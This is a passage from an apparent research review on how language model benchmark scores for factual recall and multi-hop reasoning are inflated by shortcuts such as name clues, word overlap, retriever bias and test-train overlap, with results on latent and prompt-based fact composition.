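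The Apple Watch example comes from Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, who argued that BERT owed part of its score to guessing from names. They made a harder version of LAMA by applying two filters. One deletes every question whose answer is contained in the subject's name. The other prompts BERT with only a person's first name or surname and deletes the question if the correct city, country or language is among BERT's top guesses. BERT's precision, the share of questions for which its first choice was correct, fell sharply on the remaining questions.

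This compares two sets of questions, so the fall does not directly measure how often BERT had guessed. The filter deletes the question about the Apple Watch even if BERT has learned that Apple makes it. The name filter is better evidence than the word filter because it checks that BERT itself makes the association. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists easily guessed names as one of several explanations that researchers have proposed for the LAMA results. Another is that BERT picks the closest match among words of the right type.

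A model can also do well on LAMA while paying little attention to the subject, because a few answers are correct very often. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second test from the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. These are the averages for BERT-large:

| | LAMA | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the most common correct answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
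| Questions to which BERT gave its most common answer | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| BERT's precision | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT gave its most frequent answers almost as often on the balanced test, even though the correct answers were spread evenly. Its predictions were also similar when the researchers hid the subject. Even so, BERT made some use of the subject. Always giving the most common answer would score 22.0% on LAMA, eight points below BERT, and only 1.7% on the balanced test, almost 15 points below. The 14-point fall in BERT's precision probably overstates how much the LAMA score was inflated, because the balanced test contains different facts and BERT may have learned less about the rarer answers.

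The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. For the relation "work location", precision was 11.0% with the prompt "x used to work in y" but 40.3% with "x was born in y", which expresses a different relation. The second prompt makes BERT more likely to predict places that are often correct in LAMA, so the higher score does not show that BERT had stored more facts about where people worked.

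Cao and colleagues also tested BERT with a passage before the question, such as "Jobs lives in California" followed by "Jobs was born in ...". Passages helped mainly when they contained the answer. When the researchers masked the answer in the passage, precision still rose considerably if BERT could reconstruct the hidden word from the rest of the text. Deleting the answer's name from a prompt is therefore not enough to test inference, because the remaining text can still reveal the answer, as a passage about a career in "Silicon Valley, ..." does for California.

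### The same fact under another name

If names provide clues, accuracy should change when a question uses a different name for the same person. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) with a dataset called RedirectQA. It draws on Wikipedia's redirects, which forward a reader from an alternative title such as "NYT" to the main article, "The New York Times". Each of its 14,672 facts has a question that uses the article's title and at least one that uses another name, with the same relation and correct answer.

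Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the less usual name worked better. The model answered "baseball" for José García Castro's sport, but correctly answered "football" when the question called him Pepillo II.

In a pilot with questions from an older dataset, changing the name in the question turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The paper's counts imply that Pythia-12B answered 49% of the questions correctly with the article's title and 34% with the alternative. Only the name changed, so it must account for the 15-point difference. But the experiment does not separate the effect of clues within a name from the effect of the model's familiarity with it. "Jack Back" may contain fewer clues than "David Guetta", or the model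 may not have learned who Jack Back is.

The main experiment covered 13 models, including Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o mini, and none was fully consistent. Differences in spelling, accents or punctuation had the least effect. Alternative names and abbreviations had the most, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. The models were more consistent with long versions of a name. Nishida and colleagues think this may be because long versions preserve some of the original words or their meaning.

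For ten models with public training data, the researchers also counted how often each name occurred in that data. Accuracy was higher for people and things that occurred often under any name, even after the researchers corrected for how often the name in the question occurred. This suggests that a model can learn a fact under one name and recall it under another. The evidence is only correlational, though, and the correlations are weak, between 0.06 and 0.15 across all names. When asked whether two names belonged to the same entity, Pythia-12B scored 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

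These results make wrong answers, as well as correct ones, harder to interpret. A model that answers wrongly may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it under the name used in the question. Researchers who want to select facts that a model has not memorised therefore need to ask about each fact using several names.

### Finding a passage without shared words

In a common test of long prompts, a model must answer a question about one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). In many such tests the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) minimises this overlap. In one example, the needle is a statement that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat fish-based meals. A harder version replaces "fish-based meals"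 with "brandade", so answering also requires knowing that brandade contains fish.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers. A text of 32,000 tokens is about the length of a short novel.

| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 94.4 | 48.4 | not tested |
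| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 42.7 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 29.8 | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1 | 24.5 | not tested |

All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Their scores on short texts show that they usually had the background knowledge and could connect it to the needle. The same questions became difficult when more text surrounded the needle, so the models' main problem was finding the right sentence.

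Modarressi and colleagues then changed the overlap directly. When the question used the needle's own words, Llama 3.3 70B answered almost perfectly even at 32,000 tokens, more than 50 points above its score in the table. Part of this difference arises because the direct question requires no inference from knowledge of vegans or fish. But accuracy also recovered when the researchers kept the inference and offered a choice of characters' names, one of which occurs in the needle. Accuracy fell further when an irrelevant sentence in the haystack shared a key word with the question.

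*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models and likewise concluded that standard needle tests mostly measure word matching. Accuracy declined faster with input length when the question and the needle were less similar.

Reasoning before answering helped only somewhat. On the ten hardest combinations of question and needle, a chain of thought raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 55.5% to 73.0% at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% at 32,000. OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason at length, fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with 58.6%. A written chain of thought can supply a missing connection, such as that brandade contains fish and vegans don't eat fish. The word "vegan" is then in the text, and the model can look for it.

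Some newer models have largely overcome the problem. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) extended NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. One version also included a second planted sentence that stated the connecting fact. Gemini 3 Flash cited the original needle in 99.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 95.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 64.6%, and the small open model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 11.8%. These rates can understate how often a model found the needle, since a model may use a sentence without citing it.

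Small models still have great difficulty finding a passage that shares no words with the question. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering test of the same lengths, it fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. A good score on the ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that a model can find such a passage. However, the gap of about 70 points at 32,000 tokens doesn't measure how much word overlap inflates scores, because the two tests also differ in other ways. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model processes the position of words, raised the larger Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000.

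### Search programs that favour matching names

Many systems give the model only the passages that a search program, or retriever, selects, so the retriever determines which answers the model can copy. Dense retrievers turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how similar their lists are to the question's. In principle, this lets them match a question to a passage with the same meaning but different words.

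In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that exact word matches still strongly affect which documents dense retrievers favour. They wrote pairs of documents that differ in only one respect. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one document calls the architect "Seyhun" and the other calls him "Houshang Seyhoun". Both give his date of birth, but the retrievers favoured the one that used the same name as the question.

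The researchers averaged the difference in similarity score over 250 such questions and divided the average by its standard error. A result of about 2 would be statistically significant. Two widely used retrievers, Contriever (in a version trained on search data) and Dragon+, had results of 14.4 and 16.6, so their preference for exact names is very consistent. This statistic doesn't measure how often the preference would keep the right document out of the prompt, which also depends on the competing documents.

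In a second experiment, several of the retrievers' biases favoured a document without the answer over one that contained it. For a question about who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeats the title and adds that the game had mixed reviews. The other names the publisher, Ubisoft, but places that sentence among eight unrelated ones. The best of eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in 8.0% of cases, and the worst in 0.4%. The document without the answer was also shorter and named the game earlier and more often, so shared words explain only part of this result. Few real documents are as awkward as these, but someone could write them to mislead a search program.

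The retrievers' choice of document affected GPT-4o's answers. The model answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it had the document with the evidence. With the document that the retrievers preferred, it did slightly worse than with no document, partly because it sometimes replied that the document lacked the information.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much text a retriever must return before it includes the needle from NoLiMa. For the two-hop questions, such as the one about brandade, it had to return about 1,900 characters of a 10,000-character text and more than 202,000 of a million-character text. The question about fish-based meals, which has the same needle, required far less. Neither question contains the word "vegan", so shared words alone cannot explain the difference, which comes from how closely each question's meaning resembles the needle's.

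Questions that need several facts are even harder for a retriever. On a set of questions about news articles, the ten highest-ranked passages included at least one required fact for 82% of the questions, but every required fact for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions correctly with these ten passages, and 86% when the prompt instead contained all the necessary articles and 20 others. The second condition was also easier because it involved fewer articles than the 609 the retriever had to search.

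The study did not vary the word overlap in these news questions, but one likely cause of the low figure is that the later facts share no words with the question, as in the earlier Battle of New Orleans example.

### Test questions that repeat training questions

Overlap between test and training questions is the text equivalent of the reversed facts in FB15k. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three popular sets of factual questions that their makers had split at random into training and test questions. No question was repeated word for word, but the researchers read 1,000 test questions from each set and found that 28 to 34% paraphrased a training question with the same answer. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

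Many other test questions were new but had an answer that occurred somewhere in the training data. The table gives the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, with retrieved passages | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| RAG, with retrieved passages | 44.5% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 24.8% |
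| T5-11B, from memory | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART, from memory | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The last row shows results for a simple rule that finds the training question most like the test question and repeats its answer. The rule scored slightly higher than BART, a trained language model. BART almost never answered a question correctly unless the answer was also the answer to a training question. Models that were given retrieved passages did much better on new answers because they could find those answers in the text.

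The repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test, so by these figures they contributed about 25 of T5's 36.6 points. Without them, T5 would have scored about 17%. FiD would have fallen less, from 51.4% to about 42%.

The estimates describe how the scores are made up, but they don't prove that the models would have missed the repeated questions without seeing them in training. Lewis and colleagues sorted the questions but did not change the training data, and questions people ask repeatedly may be easier because more has been written about them. They also point out that frequent answers, such as countries, are less common among the new answers. Removing the paraphrases from the training data and retraining the models would show how much of the difference is due to repetition.

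The systems in the table are now outdated, and all were trained on the matching training set. A current language model may never have been trained specifically on that set, but its general training text may include the same questions.

### Multi-hop questions with a single-hop solution

Word overlap can also let a model skip a step in a question that is meant to require two. Suppose a model must use a set of passages to answer "In which town does the chair of Tavrin Ferries live?" It is meant to find that Mira Doss chairs the company, and then that she lives in Tavrin. If only one passage says where anybody lives, the model can look for the words "lives in" and copy the town without finding out who chairs the company.

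HotpotQA, a large set of multi-hop questions from 2018, contains many questions of this kind. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested a BERT-based model that reads each paragraph separately, so it cannot combine facts from two of them. The model scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures how many words its answers share with the correct ones, and the best multi-hop systems of the time scored about the same. People who saw only some of the necessary paragraphs could still answer more than 80% of the questions. Often a question asked for a particular type of thing, such as a year or a nationality, and only one candidate in the text fitted. Like the repetition rules in forecasting, the single-paragraph model shows how well a shortcut can score, but not whether other systems use it.

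Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues designed *MuSiQue* (2022) to prevent such shortcuts. They built multi-hop questions from single-hop ones, where the answer to one question is part of the next. They also hid the bridge entity to check that each step was necessary. In the ferry example, the second step would become "In which town does ... live?" If a model could still answer "Tavrin" from the passages, they would exclude the question.

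The dataset also includes distractors, passages that look relevant but do not lead to the answer. For example, a distractor might say that Ilan Brock lives in Osmere, so that a search for "lives in" finds two towns. A model limited to single hops scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. This is strong evidence that its shortcuts worked less well, although the questions also differ.

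Experiments confirm that the choice of distractors matters. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the question and the passage with the answer the same and varied only the other passages. Distractors that a search program had picked for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as more distractors were added.

Even two-hop questions can be easy when the distractors don't resemble the needed facts. Banerjee and colleagues hid two related facts among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. The researchers attribute the high accuracy to the wording of the distractors, which made the two relevant facts easy to pick out.

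*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends questions from MuSiQue to four hops, at least one of which requires a calculation. The model gets no passages and chooses from four options. In one question, the model must name the political party that was founded a certain number of years before 1968 in the home country of the author of the play *Candida*. The number of years is the number of ways to choose a committee of three from seven candidates. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, and there are 35 possible committees, so the correct option is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

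Without a chain of thought, four commercial models chose correctly 45 to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With a chain of thought, they reached 71 to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest. When the models could answer all four steps of a question separately, they still answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without a chain of thought.

The plausible options prevent one shortcut but may create another. All four parties in the *Candida* example are Irish, so a model can answer without using the play or its author. It still needs the parties' founding dates and has to do the calculation, but two of the four hops are no longer necessary. The same could happen in many of the other questions, because the options always come from the last hop.

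The models scored much lower when they had to write the answer themselves. GPT-5.4 with a chain of thought fell from 70.8% to 27.1%. The drop is consistent with the options having helped, but the marking was also stricter because answers had to match the expected wording exactly. A more direct check would be to delete the play and its author from the question, keep the same four options and measure how far accuracy falls.

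## Combining facts from the prompt and from memory

A model that gets a two-hop question wrong may be unable to combine the two facts, or it may never have learned one of them. Researchers distinguish these cases by first asking for each fact separately. In the ferry example, they would ask who chairs Tavrin Ferries and where Mira Doss lives. If the model answers both correctly, they then ask which town the chair of Tavrin Ferries lives in. This question doesn't mention Mira Doss, so the model has to supply the bridge entity itself. In most of the tests below, it must do this without writing anything before its answer.

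In 2023 Press, Zhang and colleagues named this kind of failure the compositionality gap. It is the share of joined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those whose single facts it knows:

```
compositionality gap = joined questions answered wrongly, single facts known
                       / all joined questions with single facts known
```

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions that each combine two facts. It knows both facts for 80 of them and answers 48 of those 80 correctly, so its gap is 32/80, or 40%. The other 20 questions don't count, because a wrong answer could be due to a missing fact. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, cite the 2023 work as evidence that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

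A small gap is not enough to establish that a model combines facts, because it may have answered the joined question by a shortcut.

### Subjects and answers that never share a document

Yang and colleagues designed their 2024 test to exclude the most obvious shortcut, a direct association between the subject and the answer, such as the one between Scarlett Johansson and the United States. They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any document in their substitute for the training text. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing from part of the wording.

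They then counted how often a model answered the joined question correctly when it knew both single facts. The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

The result for countries is good evidence that models can combine facts from memory, since the usual shortcut was unavailable. It is not conclusive, because a model's real training text may contain documents that the substitute lacks. The result for years suggests that the ability is far from general, because a model that could pass any bridge entity from one lookup to the next should not do so much worse with years. However, questions with different bridges also use different relations. Training text probably mentions a country's capital much more often than the host of the Olympics in a given year, so the host may be harder to recall for reasons unrelated to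 the type of bridge.

### The same kind of chain in the prompt and in memory

Yang and colleagues' test used only facts in the model's memory. To find out how much that matters, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared facts in memory with facts in the prompt. It tested 15 open models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with written reasoning switched off.

The researchers built 200 chains of each length from one to six facts, using 30 Wikidata relations that have only one correct object, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. A two-fact example is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They excluded any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring entities, or in which a later entity's name was part of an earlier one's. Either rule would exclude the chain from Tavrin Ferries through Mira Doss to Tavrin, because the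 graph directly links the company to Tavrin as a place where it has met, and the company's name contains "Tavrin".

In the memory condition, the model received only the question, and the researchers used a chain only if the model had recalled every fact in it correctly. In the prompt condition, they stated the facts but gave every entity an invented name, so the model could not use what it had learned about the real ones. They also mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. If the question asks for a film director's birth year, the prompt therefore contains 17 directors with 17 birth years, and only the chain that begins with the right film leads to the answer.

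The decoys make this a better test of inference than the forecasting benchmarks, because a model that copied the end of a random chain would be right only one time in 17. Every question in the prompt condition is still historical by Akgül and colleagues' definition, since the answer is in the prompt.

The paper gives detailed results for the large models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. All three combined two facts correctly 100% of the time when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37 to 64% of the time when they had to recall them from memory. They still scored at least 94% with three facts from the prompt, but at most 12% with four or more from memory.

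Models also struggled with longer chains when these were given in the prompt. Kimi did best, scoring 99% for three facts, 81% for four, 58% for five and 29% for six. DeepSeek was no better than chance at five facts, and Nemotron was no better at six. Kimi's score fell by a larger proportion with each added fact. It kept 82% of its score from three facts to four, 72% from four to five and 50% from five to six. If each added fact carried the same risk of a mistake, the proportion would stay constant. This suggests that the model can do only a limited number of steps, rather than that it makes occasional slips.

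In a third condition, the prompt stated the facts under their real names, so the model could use both sources. For six facts, accuracy was 36 to 71%, compared with 4 to 29% from the prompt alone and 2 to 6% from memory alone. A model could have remembered some facts and looked up the rest in the prompt, which would shorten the chain it had to follow there. But real names also bring back the shortcut that Yang and colleagues excluded. ImplicitHop's filter removes direct links in Wikidata but not documents that mention both ends of a chain, so a model may have chosen an answer it associated with the subject over the ends of the decoy chains.

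The same weakness affects the memory condition, where it would make the scores too high, so the true gap between the prompt and memory may be even larger. Only the prompt limits the plausible answers to 17, but an advantage of about 6% from guessing can't explain the difference between 100% and 64%.

Training may explain why combining facts from memory is harder. Experiments with invented facts suggest that a model can learn two facts perfectly and still be unable to combine them. Karmim and colleagues found that this ability depended on whether training had included combined facts about the same people. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on how the model had learned the second fact.

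### Why two hops are harder in a random graph

The same three models also did badly on another ImplicitHop test, even though the prompt contained all the information they needed. The prompt lists the edges (direct links) of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes, each labelled with two random letters, as in "AB-CD, YE-LY". The model must answer questions about the nodes exactly one, two or three hops from a starting node.

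| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one such node | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
| Count such nodes | 43–69% | at most 16% | at most 16% |
| List all such nodes | 71–100% | at most 12% | at most 12% |

In a fourth task, the model had to decide whether a given node was at the stated distance. Accuracy was 93 to 100% for one hop and 49 to 56% for three hops. Random guessing would score about 50%.

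The graph questions require more than following two links, so these results do not necessarily contradict the perfect scores on two-fact chains. In a Wikidata chain, each fact leads to only one next entity, and the question names the relation to look for. In the graph, a node has three neighbours on average, the links have no names, and some branches are dead ends. The answer must also be exactly two links from the starting node. If the edges are AB-CD, CD-EF and AB-EF, a path of two links runs from AB through CD to EF, but EF is a wrong answer because it is also a direct neighbour of AB. The model must search the branches and then exclude the starting node and all its neighbours.

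Failing to exclude these nodes can't be the whole explanation. A rough calculation from the average number of links suggests that a program taking two random steps from the starting node would reach a correct answer about 64% of the time, with most errors coming from going straight back to the start. All three models scored well below that, so they probably did not chain two lookups reliably either. The lowest score, 9%, is even below the 15% or so expected from naming any node at random, which could mean that the model often named a direct neighbour.

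The format may also make each lookup harder. In the sentence "The director of X is Y", the word "director" helps identify the relevant fact. In a list of letter pairs, a model has only the two letters to go by, and either one may come before the hyphen. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the same graph and giving each edge a direction and a distinct relation name.

### Relations between invented people

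Other researchers have tested on a smaller scale how models combine facts in the prompt, with apparently conflicting results. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models two statements about three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol". They asked about a relation that followed from the statements, such as how Alice and Carol are related. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had between 600 million and 70 billion parameters. The 14 versions of the task covered family trees, orderings such as age, positive and negative interactions, and equivalence relations.

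Models with more than about ten billion parameters reliably inferred the unstated relation in most versions. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they could not have relied on what they knew about particular people.

Qin and colleagues also changed the models' internal states to find out how the models arrived at their answers. When a model reads a prompt, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. The researchers recorded these lists for the family of Alice, Beth and Carol and for a second family, Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They then replaced the numbers for the first mention of Beth with those for Eve and asked the models about the resulting mixture.

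The model answered as though Eve had taken Beth's place, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. If it had stored "has mother Daisy" as part of its representation of Eve, it should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. The model had therefore represented the family's structure separately from the names.

A second experiment tested when the model combines the two relations. In one prompt, Beth was Alice's daughter, and in the other, she was Alice's mother. In both, Beth had a daughter, Carol. The researchers took the model's activations for the statement about Carol from the second prompt and put them into the first. If the model had worked out Carol's relation to Alice while reading that statement, it should have treated Carol and Alice as sisters. In most cases, it treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter, so it had apparently stored the two links separately and combined them when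 it reached the question. Sometimes, mainly in the family trees, the answer followed the second prompt instead.

This is more direct evidence of inference than a score alone, because the answers changed as one would expect if the models had followed the links. But it applies to short prompts with only two links, and does not show how well the models would choose among many.

### Birth years that defeat smaller models

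Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports much worse results on another simple task. The prompt gives the birth years of three people. It then introduces three more, each with a statement that they share a birth year with someone in the first group. The question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group:

```
Ilan Brock was born in 1987.
Mira Doss was born in the same year as Ilan Brock.
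Mira Doss was born in ...
```

Guessing among three years scores 33.3%. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text. They included Transformers, the usual design for language models, and several alternatives. Even when the prompt contained only these statements, almost all configurations scored within five percentage points of guessing. The Transformers with eight billion parameters reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

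If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is s + (1 − s)/3. A score of 50% therefore means it solved only about a quarter of them. The models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the requested birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, so they could find a single fact. Allen-Zhu got similar results with other attributes and wordings.

The three studies of facts in the prompt differ in several ways:

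| Study | Models | Two-hop task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | One chain of two links | Reliable above about 10 billion parameters |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters | Three chains that share one relation | About 50% at best, against 33% for guessing |
| Detkov and colleagues | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | The right chain and 16 decoys | 100% |

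The task could explain part of the difference between the first two studies. Qin and colleagues' prompts contain only one chain, so a model only has to keep track of the direction to combine "daughter" and "daughter" into "granddaughter", without choosing among people. The birth-year prompts contain three similar chains, so the model must select the right link. But competing chains do not cause errors in every model. ImplicitHop has many more of them, and its three main models made no mistakes when combining two facts.

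Model size is another possible explanation for the different results. The two positive results come from larger models, and Allen-Zhu's study had partial successes only at its largest model size. But small models can learn to follow several links if their training includes suitable examples. In earlier experiments that Allen-Zhu describes, a Transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters, trained on a synthetic multi-hop retrieval task, quickly became nearly perfect at it. Eight billion parameters are therefore more than enough for two hops, at least with the small design change that this Transformer had.

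That suggests training is an important cause. Allen-Zhu tested the models after pre-training on web text, before any further training on instructions or reasoning. They had also been trained on much less text than comparable released models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with one trillion for some of the tested models. Models may learn this skill slowly from web text, needing either a great deal of it or many parameters, whereas they learn it quickly from direct examples. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends including such examples early in pre-training.

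No study has varied size, training and task independently, so this explanation remains tentative. A direct check would be fairly easy because 16 of Allen-Zhu's trained models are public. Researchers could test those models on the family questions and Qin and colleagues' models on the birth-year questions.

The results for small models are also relevant to the forecasting experiments with Llama-2-7B. Multi-hop retrieval can add a company's chair and her home town to the prompt, but a model of this size may be unable to connect the company to the town through her. If so, it would gain little beyond another town to copy, which is consistent with how rarely its answers from outside the prompt were correct.

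### Frontier models on two and three natural facts

Most of the tests so far used open models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested the strongest commercial models of the time on facts from memory. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

The bridge in these questions is usually a number, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model must recall the age and then find the element with that number. Greenblatt chose largely unrelated facts so that the training text was unlikely to connect the subject with the answer. He also arranged the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of questions about the single facts correctly, so recalling them individually was not the difficulty.

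| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. The count contains no information about the question, but the model performs a round of computation for each number, so it has more opportunities to retrieve and combine facts. GPT-4, from 2023, scored only 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops.

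These scores show progress on a kind of question that earlier models did especially badly on. Yang and colleagues found a success rate of about 5% when the bridge was a year, and Greenblatt's bridges are also numbers. The two tests use different questions, so their scores can't be compared directly, but GPT-4 scored low on the newer test, which makes it unlikely that that test's questions are just easier.

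The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the others because its developer does not let users switch off reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by starting the model's answer for it and marking any response with visible reasoning as wrong. The model could still have done some reasoning that was not visible, and Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the scores.

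In a further experiment, the models had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic number of one element and the age at which someone died. Neither number depends on the other, so a model can look them up in parallel. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these questions correctly when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.0% correctly with filler. In a harder version, the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, and accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models could therefore recall two facts at once fairly easily but struggled to use the result to look up another.

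In the second experiment, Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt, giving Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of years and Nobel Prize winners. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. From memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which reached only 31% on two-hop questions. Like ImplicitHop, Greenblatt's results show a large advantage from having facts in the prompt, though the models and questions differ.

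Accuracy also depended on which facts the questions used. On a set with more prominent facts, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A single percentage is therefore only an approximate measure of a model's two-hop ability.

Models released later in 2026 can follow longer chains. Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, asking each at least 20 times with reasoning switched off. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named, and the versions differ in how they identify the city. Each row of the table adds a step to the one above:

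| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is around four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, and the table shows a few examples that Subramani picked as instructive. Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% across the four versions, and guessing the airport would not explain that drop. A model could guess it without identifying the city, because few airports are named after inventors, but the guess would work equally well in every version. The last score is weak evidence because most surnames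 have four to nine letters, so a guess would often be right.

Subramani suggests that Astra benefits from a looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once. If so, part of the earlier difficulty came from how models were built, and tests on older models will underestimate what newer ones can infer.

### What a chain of thought restores

Writing out the intermediate steps removes most of the difficulty. With reasoning allowed, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions correctly, and more than 95% at every chain length. That includes the four-hop questions, on which no model had clearly beaten chance without reasoning. The effect was smaller on Gu and colleagues' four-hop questions, where accuracy stayed below 75% even with a chain of thought. Those questions include a calculation, and the models could not always recall the individual facts.

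The difference between using facts from memory and using facts from the prompt suggests why written reasoning helps so much. Once a model has written "The chair of Tavrin Ferries is Mira Doss", the bridge entity is in the text, and the remaining question is where Mira Doss lives. The model has split a two-hop question into two single-hop questions, each of which it can answer. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, attribute most of the improvement in models' abilities since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

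A chain of thought can't supply a fact the model lacks, and it doesn't prevent every error even when all the facts are available. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, examined the written steps of three small open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 866 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset, and checked that the passages in the prompt contained enough evidence for the correct answer. Each model answered every question, and 81.4% of the 2,598 answers were correct.

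People then checked whether the evidence supported each step, whether the steps addressed the question and whether they led to the answer. Of the 484 wrong answers, 132 followed steps that were all supported. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly wrote that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960, and concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was born earlier, but then answered "Please Give".

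In 145 responses, the evidence supported every step but the reasoning as a whole failed, although a few of these responses still gave the correct answer. In 69 of them, the steps established the correct answer but the model gave a different one, as in the film example. In 51, the steps addressed a different question, and in the other 25 they stopped too early. Most of the remaining wrong answers had at least one unsupported step.

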